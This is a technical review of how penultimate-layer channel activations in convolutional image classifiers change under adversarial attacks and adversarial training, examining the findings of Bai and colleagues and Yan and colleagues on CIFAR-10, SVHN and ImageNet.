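# How penultimate-layer channel activations differ between standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks

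## The last feature layer, adversarial training, and how channel activity is measured

A convolutional image classifier passes a picture through layers of learned filters and turns their responses into a score for each class. These networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows how a network computes its scores can usually make it misclassify a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. The most dependable defence so far is *adversarial training*, in which engineers create adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly.

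Adversarial training is only partly effective, and some researchers have looked for the reason inside the network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared how strongly and how often the filters of the last feature layer respond to ordinary and attacked images, with and without adversarial training. They reported that attacks strengthen the responses and spread them over more filters, and that adversarial training removes the added strength but only part of the spread. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *CIFS* with the filters in a different order. Both groups worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 1,000 test images per class.

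### From filters to a class score

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and records how well each patch matches the filter's pattern. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a *feature map* or *channel*. Most networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers apply their filters to the maps from earlier ones, so the first filters tend to respond to edges and colours and the last ones to larger patterns, such as parts of objects.

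ResNet-18, the network behind most of the measurements, consists of one convolutional layer, eight residual blocks with two convolutional layers each, and a final linear layer. A residual block adds its own input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The eighth block puts out 512 channels, and this output is the *penultimate layer*. The network does not use the full maps to choose a class. It first averages each one over its height $H$ and width $W$, an operation called global average pooling:

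$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j)$$

Here $f_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel $k$ at one position when the input is image $x$. The average $a_k(x)$ is the *channel activation*, one number per channel and image. Averaging discards where in the image a pattern occurred, so a weak response everywhere and a strong one in a corner can give the same activation.

The final linear layer has one weight for every pair of class and channel. The score of class $c$, also called its logit, is

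$$s_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(x) + b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. The class with the highest score is the answer. Because ReLU leaves no negative activations, the sign of the weight settles whether a channel counts for a class or against it. Yan and colleagues define the *relevance* of a channel as the rate at which the class score rises with the channel's activation. At the penultimate layer that rate is simply $w_{c,k}$. They call a channel positively relevant if the number is above zero and negatively relevant otherwise.

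If an attack changes the activations by $\Delta a_k$, the formula implies that the score of a wrong class $c$ relative to the true class $y$ rises by $\sum_k (w_{c,k}-w_{y,k})\,\Delta a_k$. Many small changes can add up to a large one if each has the same sign as its channel's weight difference, while a big change in a channel with equal weights for both classes does not affect their order. So we need the weights as well as a plot of the activations to tell how much damage an attack has done.

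In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) traces part of the weakness of ordinary networks to this last step. Wang measured the angle between an image's activation vector and each class's weight vector in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The angle averaged about 67 degrees for the image's own class and 90 degrees for the others, so even the right class matches only loosely. Wang also took a normally trained ResNet-34 and replaced the weighted sum with the distance from the activation vector to a typical vector for each class. Under a very small attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed high with the distance rule and collapsed with the weighted sum.

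### Attacks within 8/255

Image files store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these values divided by 255. The standard rule for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each value by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 of the 255 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an altered image $x'$ as adversarial for a correctly classified image $x$ if it stays within this bound, is still a valid image, and is assigned a different class by the network. The channel studies use "adversarial" more loosely. When Yan and colleagues average activations over attacked images, they include every test image of a class, even those on which the attack failed.

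To find $x'$, most attacks follow the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The usual choice is the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y = e^{s_y}/\sum_c e^{s_c}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes whether the loss would rise or fall with each pixel value and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

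$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point within the bound, and after each step pushes any value that has strayed outside back to the edge:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

PGD-20 means 20 such steps. The *Carlini-Wagner attack* (C&W) targets the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score, $\max_{c\neq y}s_c - s_y$, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Both channel studies maximise this difference with PGD steps.

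Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for PGD as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find images with much higher loss. Later work on evaluation showed that this does not hold for every network.

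### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, within the bound, that raises the loss most. The outer part searches for network parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst loss low on average. In practice, a training program attacks each image in a batch using the current network, then updates the parameters on the attacked copies with their correct labels. It must run the attack again for the next batch because the network has changed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both Bai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues use PGD-10 with steps of 2/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment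 Studies* that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each round of training by about nine.

Two variants recur in the channel literature. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on the natural image and adds a penalty when the network's answer shifts under attack:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

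CE is the cross-entropy, $p(x)$ is the full list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. A larger $\lambda$ makes predictions more stable but somewhat lowers accuracy on natural images. MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues published in 2020, applies a strengthened cross-entropy to the attacked image. It also multiplies the KL penalty by $1-p_y(x)$, which gives more weight to images whose correct class has a low probability even without an attack.

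These losses constrain the network's output scores and probabilities. None contains a term for individual channels, so any pattern in the channels after adversarial training is a by-product of learning to classify correctly.

### Magnitude, frequency and sort order

Two summaries turn thousands of channel activations into something a researcher can plot. For a set $S$ of images, the *activation magnitude* of channel $k$ is its mean activation:

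$$m_k(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} a_k(x)$$

The *firing frequency* is the number of images for which the activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$n_k(S) = \#\{x\in S : a_k(x) > \tau\}, \qquad \tau = 0.01 \times \text{the largest channel activation}$$

Dividing $n_k$ by the number of images converts the count to a share. Researchers compute both summaries on natural images and again on their attacked versions.

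In a small example, the last layer has four channels, A to D, and the network processes three images. On image 1, filter A gives raw responses of 5, −3, 1 and 2 at the four positions of a 2 by 2 map. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so channel A's activation is the average of 5, 0, 1 and 2, which is 2.00. The table lists this activation, invented values for the rest, and a final-layer weight for one class.

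| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Magnitude | Firings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.0 |

The largest activation is 4.00, so the threshold is 0.04. Channel C exceeds the threshold on all three images, although its activations are small. Channel B has more than twice the magnitude of C but exceeds the threshold on only one image. With a bias of 0.1, the class score of image 1 is 0.5 × 2.00 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 2.0 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 1.22. On image 3, channel B is active and has a negative weight, and the score falls to −1.06.

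Channel D's count depends on which maximum sets the threshold. If the threshold is 1% of the largest activation on each image separately, it drops to 0.015 on image 3, and D fires there once. Neither group specifies which maximum it takes. Bai and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of the largest activation value in their main text, but describe it as 1% of the largest activation count in an appendix. They also tried 0.5% and 5% and found the same general pattern with some noise, so the ambiguity probably has little effect on the shape of a curve, though it matters more for reproducing an exact count. They advise against comparing frequencies between networks because the threshold depends on each network's largest activation.

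The magnitudes need similar care because Yan and colleagues divide them by the largest one before plotting. In the example, this would turn 2.00, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.01 into 1.00, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.005.

The numbering of channels in a trained network is arbitrary, so a plot needs some order along its horizontal axis. This report calls such a plot a *sorted channel profile*. The two studies use three orders between them:

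- In their magnitude plots, Bai and colleagues sort each curve by its own size, from the largest value to the smallest. The same position can then stand for different channels in the natural and the adversarial curve.
- In their frequency plots, they sort the channels by firing frequency on natural images and use that order for both curves.
- Yan and colleagues sort by the final-layer weight for the class in question, and use that order for magnitudes and frequencies alike.

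Sorting the example's channels by magnitude gives the order A, B, C, D. Sorting by frequency gives C, A, B, D, and sorting by weight gives D, C, A, B.

### Robust accuracy and the choice of checkpoint

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, so researchers estimate it by running attacks and measuring the share of images the network still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause more errors.

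The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein identified two ways PGD fails. First, a fixed step size often leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre result. Second, when a network puts almost all its probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. They demonstrated the second failure on a published CIFAR-10 network. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its answers, and the resulting estimate of its robustness was much more accurate.

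Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 altered images.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on more than 50 networks from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks. Results labelled AutoAttack are not always comparable. Yan and colleagues, for example, used only two of the four attacks, on 2,000 test images.

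AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every network. An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence, for instance to target an extra module that the defence adds to the network. It can expose weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses.

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for too long lowers the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, whereas ordinary networks can usually train for as long as the budget allows without losing test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their network reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% against PGD-10 shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates). By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They named this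 *robust overfitting* and also found it on three other datasets and in networks of other sizes. Stopping early avoided the drop and let plain adversarial training match TRADES and most other refinements of the time.

For this reason papers often report two saved states of a network, the *best checkpoint* and the *last*. Bai and colleagues give both for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with these robust accuracies in per cent:

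| Training method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.01 | 46.50 | 46.58 | 41.90 |
| TRADES | 53.05 | 52.80 | 48.28 | 47.46 |
| MART | 54.92 | 52.67 | 47.06 | 45.45 |

Plain adversarial training loses about five points between the two checkpoints under either attack, while TRADES loses less than one. At the best checkpoint, MART leads under PGD-20 but TRADES leads under AutoAttack, so an advantage of two or three points under PGD-20 alone is weak evidence that one method is more robust than another.

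The checkpoint matters for the channel plots too. Yan and colleagues plot the channels of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 46.6% robust accuracy against PGD-20, the figure they report for the last of 120 epochs. The same network reached 50.6% around epoch 75, so the plots describe a network past its most robust point, and some of what they show may come from overfitting.

All of these networks are well behind the current best. In 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the field's main leaderboard, remains a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average of 53.44% for the leaderboard's 98 networks. The leading network is a WideResNet-94-16, a far deeper and wider residual network than ResNet-18, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained it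 on 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard's three ResNet-18 entries score between 51% and 56%. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is still a common test case for defences that act on activations, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

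## Channels sorted by size and firing frequency in ResNet-18, VGG16 and ResNet-152

Bai and colleagues began with two networks on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and the older VGG16, which has no residual connections. Both have 512 channels in the penultimate layer. They trained a standard and an adversarially trained version of each, attacked the test images with PGD-20, and recorded the channel activations for the natural and attacked images.

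The magnitude plots show each channel's average over the test images, with no stated restriction to one class. The frequency plots cover a single class, such as class 0 (airplanes), so a channel's count can run from 0 to 1,000. The two kinds of plot therefore seem to describe different groups of images.

### Attacks raise magnitudes in standard networks

In the standard ResNet-18 and VGG16, activation magnitudes are generally higher for attacked images than for natural ones, which Bai and colleagues call a "signal-boosting effect". In the adversarially trained versions, the curves for attacked and natural images lie much closer together. Bai and colleagues attribute this to lower magnitudes on attacked images. They do not say whether they rescaled the activations before plotting, so the safest reading of "lower" is relative to the natural curve of the same network.

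VGG16 has many more channels with magnitudes at or near zero than ResNet-18, under both standard and adversarial training. A typical VGG16 prediction therefore uses fewer channels, and much of the VGG16 plot is a flat tail with little to compare.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, had already noticed something similar by eye in feature maps from the middle of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes). A channel's strong responses fell mostly on the object in a clean image, but the same channel also responded to irrelevant parts of the picture in the attacked copy. Extra responses like these would raise a channel's spatial average, which fits the higher magnitudes in the standard networks. But Xie and colleagues found this noise hard to measure, and especially to compare between networks,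 because a change in architecture or training tends to alter the size of all the features.

Bai and colleagues also write that the boost makes the distortion accumulate from input to output. Their magnitude plots cover only the penultimate layer, so they cannot show whether the distortion grows from layer to layer.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) independently supports the narrower gap after adversarial training. The study mainly uses ResNet-50 and compares the distributions of whole feature vectors instead of averaging one channel at a time. Natural and attacked images have substantially different distributions in standard networks and closely matching ones in adversarially trained networks.

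However, two nearly identical magnitude curves do not rule out that an attack has removed differences the classifier needs. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines a PreAct ResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with the order of operations changed inside each block) after a form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the images' average feature values moved closer together, so the images became harder to tell apart. This can happen without any change in the overall mean, so magnitude curves may not show it.

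### The Lipschitz explanation

Bai and colleagues explain the narrower gap by a smaller *Lipschitz constant* in the deeper layers. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. For a function $h$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|h(x')-h(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. Suppose we treat one channel's activation as the function and measure the distance between images by the largest change to any pixel value. If the channel has constant $L_k$, an attack within the usual bound can change its activation by at most

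$$|a_k(x')-a_k(x)| \le L_k\cdot\frac{8}{255}$$

The same limit applies to the average over many images, so it also caps the gap between the channel's natural and adversarial magnitudes. The gap can be at most 1.57 with a constant of 50 and 0.78 with a constant of 25. If adversarial training lowers these constants, it also lowers the limit on how much an attack can change the activations.

This idea is reasonable, but Bai and colleagues did not measure any Lipschitz constants. Neither of the two earlier papers they cite establishes the claim about deeper layers.

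*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) estimates the Lipschitz constant of a whole network from the largest gradient of its output on any test image. For a 34-layer ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) on CIFAR-10, the estimate fell from 13.70 with standard training to 6.27 after adversarial training with FGSM, and to 5.22 after training with a one-step attack of limited Euclidean length. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 1.89 to about 0.7 with either attack. The network as a whole therefore becomes less sensitive, but these gradients run from the image to the output and do not isolate the last feature layer.

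The other paper looks inside the network. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, split a network $f$ into a first part $h$, from the image to some inner layer, and a second part $g$, from that layer to the output. The constants of the parts limit the constant of the whole:

$$L_f \le L_g\,L_h$$

The inequality does not work in reverse. A network can have a small overall constant even if one of its parts has a large one. This can happen if the second part does not respond to the directions in which the first part is most sensitive.

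Kumari and colleagues estimated the constants by adding small amounts of noise and measuring how far the output moved. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), the estimate for the whole network was lower after adversarial training than after standard training, but they found "no such pattern" for the second parts. They also attacked the inner layers directly and found that adversarially trained networks were less robust there than at the input. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial training reliably makes the deeper layers less sensitive. They do not directly test the channel explanation, because channel activations depend on the first part of the network, $h$, and the estimates cover only the whole network and the second parts.

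More recent measurements leave the same gap. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) again finds smaller values for whole networks after several kinds of adversarial training. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares the norms of individual layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. The norms were comparable in standard and adversarially trained networks, except in RegNet and SENet, where they were much larger after adversarial training. Adversarial training evidently does not have to reduce the norm of each layer.

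Layer norms, however, are a poor guide to how a network behaves on actual images. Finlay and colleagues multiplied the norms of all layers together and got upper bounds of $10^{12}$ to $10^{23}$ on the Lipschitz constants of networks whose measured values were on the order of 10. A direct test would measure how much the penultimate activations change when real images are changed slightly, and it would have to account for the activations' scale. Doubling every activation and halving every final-layer weight would leave the class scores the same but double the Lipschitz constant of $h$.

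Even a successful test would not explain why attacks on standard networks mostly increase the activations, because the Lipschitz constant limits increases and decreases equally.

### Attacked images fire the channels more evenly

The frequency plots order channels by how often natural images activate them. For the standard ResNet-18, the curve for natural images falls from left to right, and the curve for adversarial images is flatter. Adversarial airplane images often activate channels that natural airplane images rarely activate, and they activate some of the usual airplane channels less often. Bai and colleagues report the same pattern for the other classes.

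The lower counts on the left show that the attack redistributes activity between channels as well as adding to it. If the attack only multiplied every activation by the same factor, the magnitudes would rise, but the frequencies would not change as long as the threshold rose by that factor too.

After adversarial training, natural and attacked airplane images activate most channels about equally often. The main exception is roughly channels 350 to 500 of the 512, which natural airplane images rarely activate and attacked ones still activate more often.

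Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that the problem of uniform activation "remains" after adversarial training. The plot supports the weaker claim that adversarial training brings the two frequency curves much closer together but leaves a difference among the rarely used channels. They do not quantify that difference.

The magnitude plots include both ResNet-18 and VGG16, but the frequency plots cover only residual networks. We therefore do not know whether attacks even out firing frequency across channels in VGG16, where many channels have almost no activity to begin with.

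### Other training methods and datasets

Bai and colleagues repeated the frequency measurement with TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10, and with standard and adversarial training on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For SVHN, they used images of one digit class and the PGD-20 attack with a bound of 8/255. They also compared two ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet. The table lists where they describe excess firing on attacked images or, for TRADES and MART, which channels they call redundant.

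| Network and data | Training | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | Rarely used channels on the right |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | About 350 to 500 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES and MART | About 200 to 512 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Standard | About 200 to 500 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Adversarial | About 250 to 400 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Standard | Firing more even, no range given |
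| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Adversarial | Frequencies still higher, no range given |

The numbers are positions in each network's own sorted list, so the wider range for TRADES and MART does not mean that these methods leave a bigger problem than plain adversarial training. Some rarely used channels remain active under attack after every kind of adversarial training tested.

They also plotted three defences that change or constrain the features in other ways:

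- k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer, in this case the top 20%. Attacked images still fired channels around 350 to 500.
- Stochastic Activation Pruning keeps activations at random, with larger ones more likely to survive. The range there was about 380 to 500.
- Prototype Conformity Loss trains the network to group the features of each class together and to keep the classes apart. Attacked images frequently fired channels around 150 to 250.

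Even a rule that sets 80% of a layer's values to zero does not keep the rarely used channels inactive, since an attack can make their activations large enough to be among the 20% that are kept.

The ImageNet comparison is the only one with large photographs and a much larger network. Bai and colleagues attacked 5,900 dog images from the validation set with PGD-30, using steps of 1/255 and a bound of 16/255, twice the usual bound for CIFAR-10. In a standard ResNet-152, firing was again spread more evenly across channels for the attacked images than for the natural ones. In an adversarially trained ResNet-152, the two frequency curves were closer, but the channels still fired more often on the attacked images.

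The researchers downloaded both ResNet-152 networks because adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation. The adversarially trained network came from the code repository of Xie and colleagues, who took about 52 hours to train their own ResNet-152 on 128 GPUs. The downloaded adversarially trained network classified 62.32% of clean validation images correctly, compared with 78.91% for a ResNet-152 with standard training. Its accuracy was 52.5% under a 10-step attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack.

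Those figures are for *targeted* attacks, which push the network toward a particular wrong class, here one picked at random. Xie and colleagues also trained with targeted attacks. Bai and colleagues do not mention a target for their PGD-30. If they used the more common untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong class, they tested the network on a type it had not trained on. That could account for some of the remaining difference in frequency.

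The choice of images also makes the result harder to interpret. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, with 50 validation images for each. A channel that fires only for one breed would fire on less than 1% of the 5,900 natural images and count as rarely used, even if the network depends on it to recognise that breed. An attack that changes the predicted breed could then activate the channel without making the network any less likely to classify the image as a dog. The ImageNet plots confirm that a difference in frequency can persist after adversarial training in a large network, but they are weaker evidence of what the extra firing represents.

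### Are rarely used channels non-robust features?

Bai and colleagues interpret the rarely used channels as non-robust features. They reason that a robust channel responds to a general pattern of its class, so most natural images of that class should activate it. On this reasoning, a channel that seldom activates must respond to something less typical, and an attack that activates it disturbs the next layer. They also call these channels redundant and less important for the prediction. Their CAS module, which learns to suppress such channels, follows from this interpretation.

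The distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), where it has a precise meaning. They consider two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and count any function $f$ from images to numbers as a feature. Each feature is rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label on natural images:

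$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust* feature passes the first test but fails the second. Ilyas and colleagues treat a deep network's penultimate-layer activations as its learned features, so this definition applies to the channels in the plots. But the definition requires non-robust features to be predictive, which is hard to reconcile with calling them redundant.

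Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images, chose a wrong class for each, and made a small adversarial change so that a standard network assigned the image to that class. They then relabelled each image with the wrong class and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels in this training set look wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on unmodified test images with their true labels. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with the class in natural images.

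A second experiment used new training images whose penultimate activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of the originals. Standard training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. Images built using a standard network instead produced a network that was still accurate but had almost no robustness. Evidently, a standard network can get much of its accuracy from features that an attack can reverse.

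A channel that seldom fires on airplanes may well be useful in this sense. Suppose a channel fires on 5% of airplanes and 60% of ships. It appears at the far right of the airplane plot, but whether it fires is good evidence of whether an image shows an airplane or a ship. Ilyas and colleagues reverse the sign of any feature that correlates negatively with the label. A low count within one class cannot distinguish this channel from one that fires rarely on every class and contributes almost nothing.

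The plots do not show which channels are robust either. To apply the second formula, we would need to attack each channel separately to find the image change that most reduces its correlation with the label, using images from several classes. PGD-20 raises the loss of the whole network, and the frequency plot shows the effects on only one class. The plot can show that a channel is easy to disturb, but a channel that doesn't change under this attack might still change under another.

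The standard ResNet-18 provides evidence against equating frequently firing channels with robust ones. The attack reduces the firing of channels that fire often on natural airplane images. If those channels were robust in the everyday sense, the attack should hardly change their firing.

A simpler explanation could account for much of the flattening in the standard network. The final layer's only input is the channel activations, so an attack that makes the network call an airplane a ship must have changed them in a way that favours "ship". Across many airplanes and several wrong classes, we would expect the usual airplane channels to fire less and other classes' channels to fire more. The more even firing would then be part of how the misclassification happens, whether or not the channels are robust.

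The same reasoning applies to the smaller difference after adversarial training. A standard network misclassifies nearly every image under PGD-20, but the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Bai and colleagues still classifies nearly half of them correctly, so its adversarial curve includes many images on which the attack failed. Plotting successful and unsuccessful attacks separately would help. If the extra firing in channels 350 to 500 came mostly from misclassified images, it would be more closely linked to the network's errors, though this would not prove that the firing causes them.

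*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* offers a different explanation for the remaining errors. Because natural and attacked images have such similar feature distributions after adversarial training, the paper suggests that the attacks that still succeed probably turn one ordinary feature vector into another. If so, an attacked airplane could have the activations of an ordinary ship, with no unusual channel activity. Rarely used channels could still contribute to the errors, but eliminating their extra firing might leave many errors in place.

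Researchers have also questioned the theory of non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes testing whether a network can learn good representations from these features alone, to find out whether patterns that look like noise to people are useful in the way that natural image features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", do not directly use non-robust features but exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights. If a rarely used channel responds to such a bug, the channel is fragile, but it need not carry the predictive information that the 2019 definition requires.

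The word "redundant" is also confusing because *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) uses it differently, for feature maps that nearly duplicate one another, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The paper reports more such maps after adversarial training. Neither sense implies the other, since two duplicates can both fire on every airplane, and a channel that hardly ever fires may have no duplicate. "Rarely used" is a better name for the channels on the right of the frequency plots because it describes only what Bai and colleagues counted.

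A rarely used channel can still be important. For example, a channel that fires on only 20 of 1,000 natural airplane images can determine the prediction for an attacked airplane image if its weight for "ship" is large.

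## Channels sorted by their weight for the true class

Whether a channel helps or harms the prediction depends on its final-layer weights, not on how often it fires. Yan and colleagues ordered the channels in their plots by these weights. They compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the PGD-20 attack. The standard network misclassified every attacked image, while the adversarially trained one classified 46.6% correctly.

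Each plot covers the test images of one class, with the channels sorted by their weight for that class, highest on the left. This order stays the same even for attacked images that the network assigns to another class.

Sorting channels from the largest to the smallest weight for the true class puts the positively relevant channels, whose weights are above zero, first and the negatively relevant ones last. The same order applies to every image of a class because relevance at the penultimate layer is a fixed weight, whereas in earlier layers it is a gradient that can differ between images. The order differs between classes, so rank 400 for automobiles is generally a different channel from rank 400 for cats. The ranks also don't match the positions in Bai and colleagues' plots, which sort channels by frequency.

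### Attacks move activity to negatively weighted channels

In the standard network, natural images activate the channels positively relevant to their class strongly and often. Attacked images activate these channels less and the negatively relevant ones more. Both changes lower the score of the true class.

A small example shows how much each channel can contribute. Suppose the last layer has four channels, the true class is automobile, and an attack changes the activations as follows (the numbers are invented and the bias is zero):

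| Channel | Weight | Natural activation | Adversarial activation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.30 |

The automobile score is 0.80 + 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.87 before the attack and 0.72 + 0.15 − 0.06 − 0.36 = 0.45 after it. Channel 4 accounts for 0.30 of the 0.42 drop. The strongest channel accounts for only 0.08, so looking only at the left end of the plot would miss most of the drop.

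The same sum works for averages, because the score is linear in the activations. If $\Delta m_k$ is the difference between a channel's adversarial and natural magnitude for class $y$, the average score of that class changes by

$$\Delta \bar{s}_y = \sum_k w_{y,k}\,\Delta m_k$$

This sum must use the original magnitudes, before division by the maximum. Yan and colleagues do not report it, so their plots show which channels lower the score but not by how much.

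Research on *neural collapse* helps to explain both the natural pattern and its reversal. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that late in training each class's final-layer weights become proportional to the class's average activations minus the average over all classes:

$$w_{c,k} \propto \mu_{c,k} - \mu_{k}$$

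Here $\mu_{c,k}$ is the average activation of channel $k$ on training images of class $c$, and $\mu_k$ is its average over all training images. A positive weight then means that images of class $c$ activate the channel more than average, so we should expect natural images to activate the positively weighted channels of their own class.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined how an attack changes this arrangement. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 and a VGG11 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and attacked the training images with ten PGD steps. They grouped the attacked images by the class the network assigned to them and compared each group's average activations with those of natural images of that class. After they subtracted the overall average, the two usually pointed in nearly the same direction, whereas the averages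 of two different classes lie about 96 degrees apart. In what they call "cluster leaping", an attacked automobile image that the network classifies as a truck has roughly the activations of a natural truck image.

An untargeted attack only has to raise the loss for the true class, so it could have produced activations unlike those of any class. But if the activations do leap to another class, channels that are typical of the new class and untypical of the old one must become more active. Many of these channels have negative weights for the true class, so the reversal in the standard network, like the more even firing, is probably part of the misclassification itself. However, Su and colleagues measured the leap on training images, whereas Yan and colleagues plotted test images, on which neural collapse is weaker.

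### About 150 channels stay over-active after adversarial training

In the adversarially trained network, natural and attacked images produce much more similar curves. The attacked images keep more activity in the positively weighted channels and gain less in the negatively weighted ones. The main exception is around 150 channels between ranks 350 and 512, whose activations are still much higher for attacked images than for natural ones. These channels have negative weights, so the extra activation lowers the true class's score.

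In the frequency measurements, the remaining excess was in channels that natural images of the class rarely activate. Such channels may have positive, negative or negligible weights for the class. Sorting by weight also shows that at least part of the excess lowers the true class's score.

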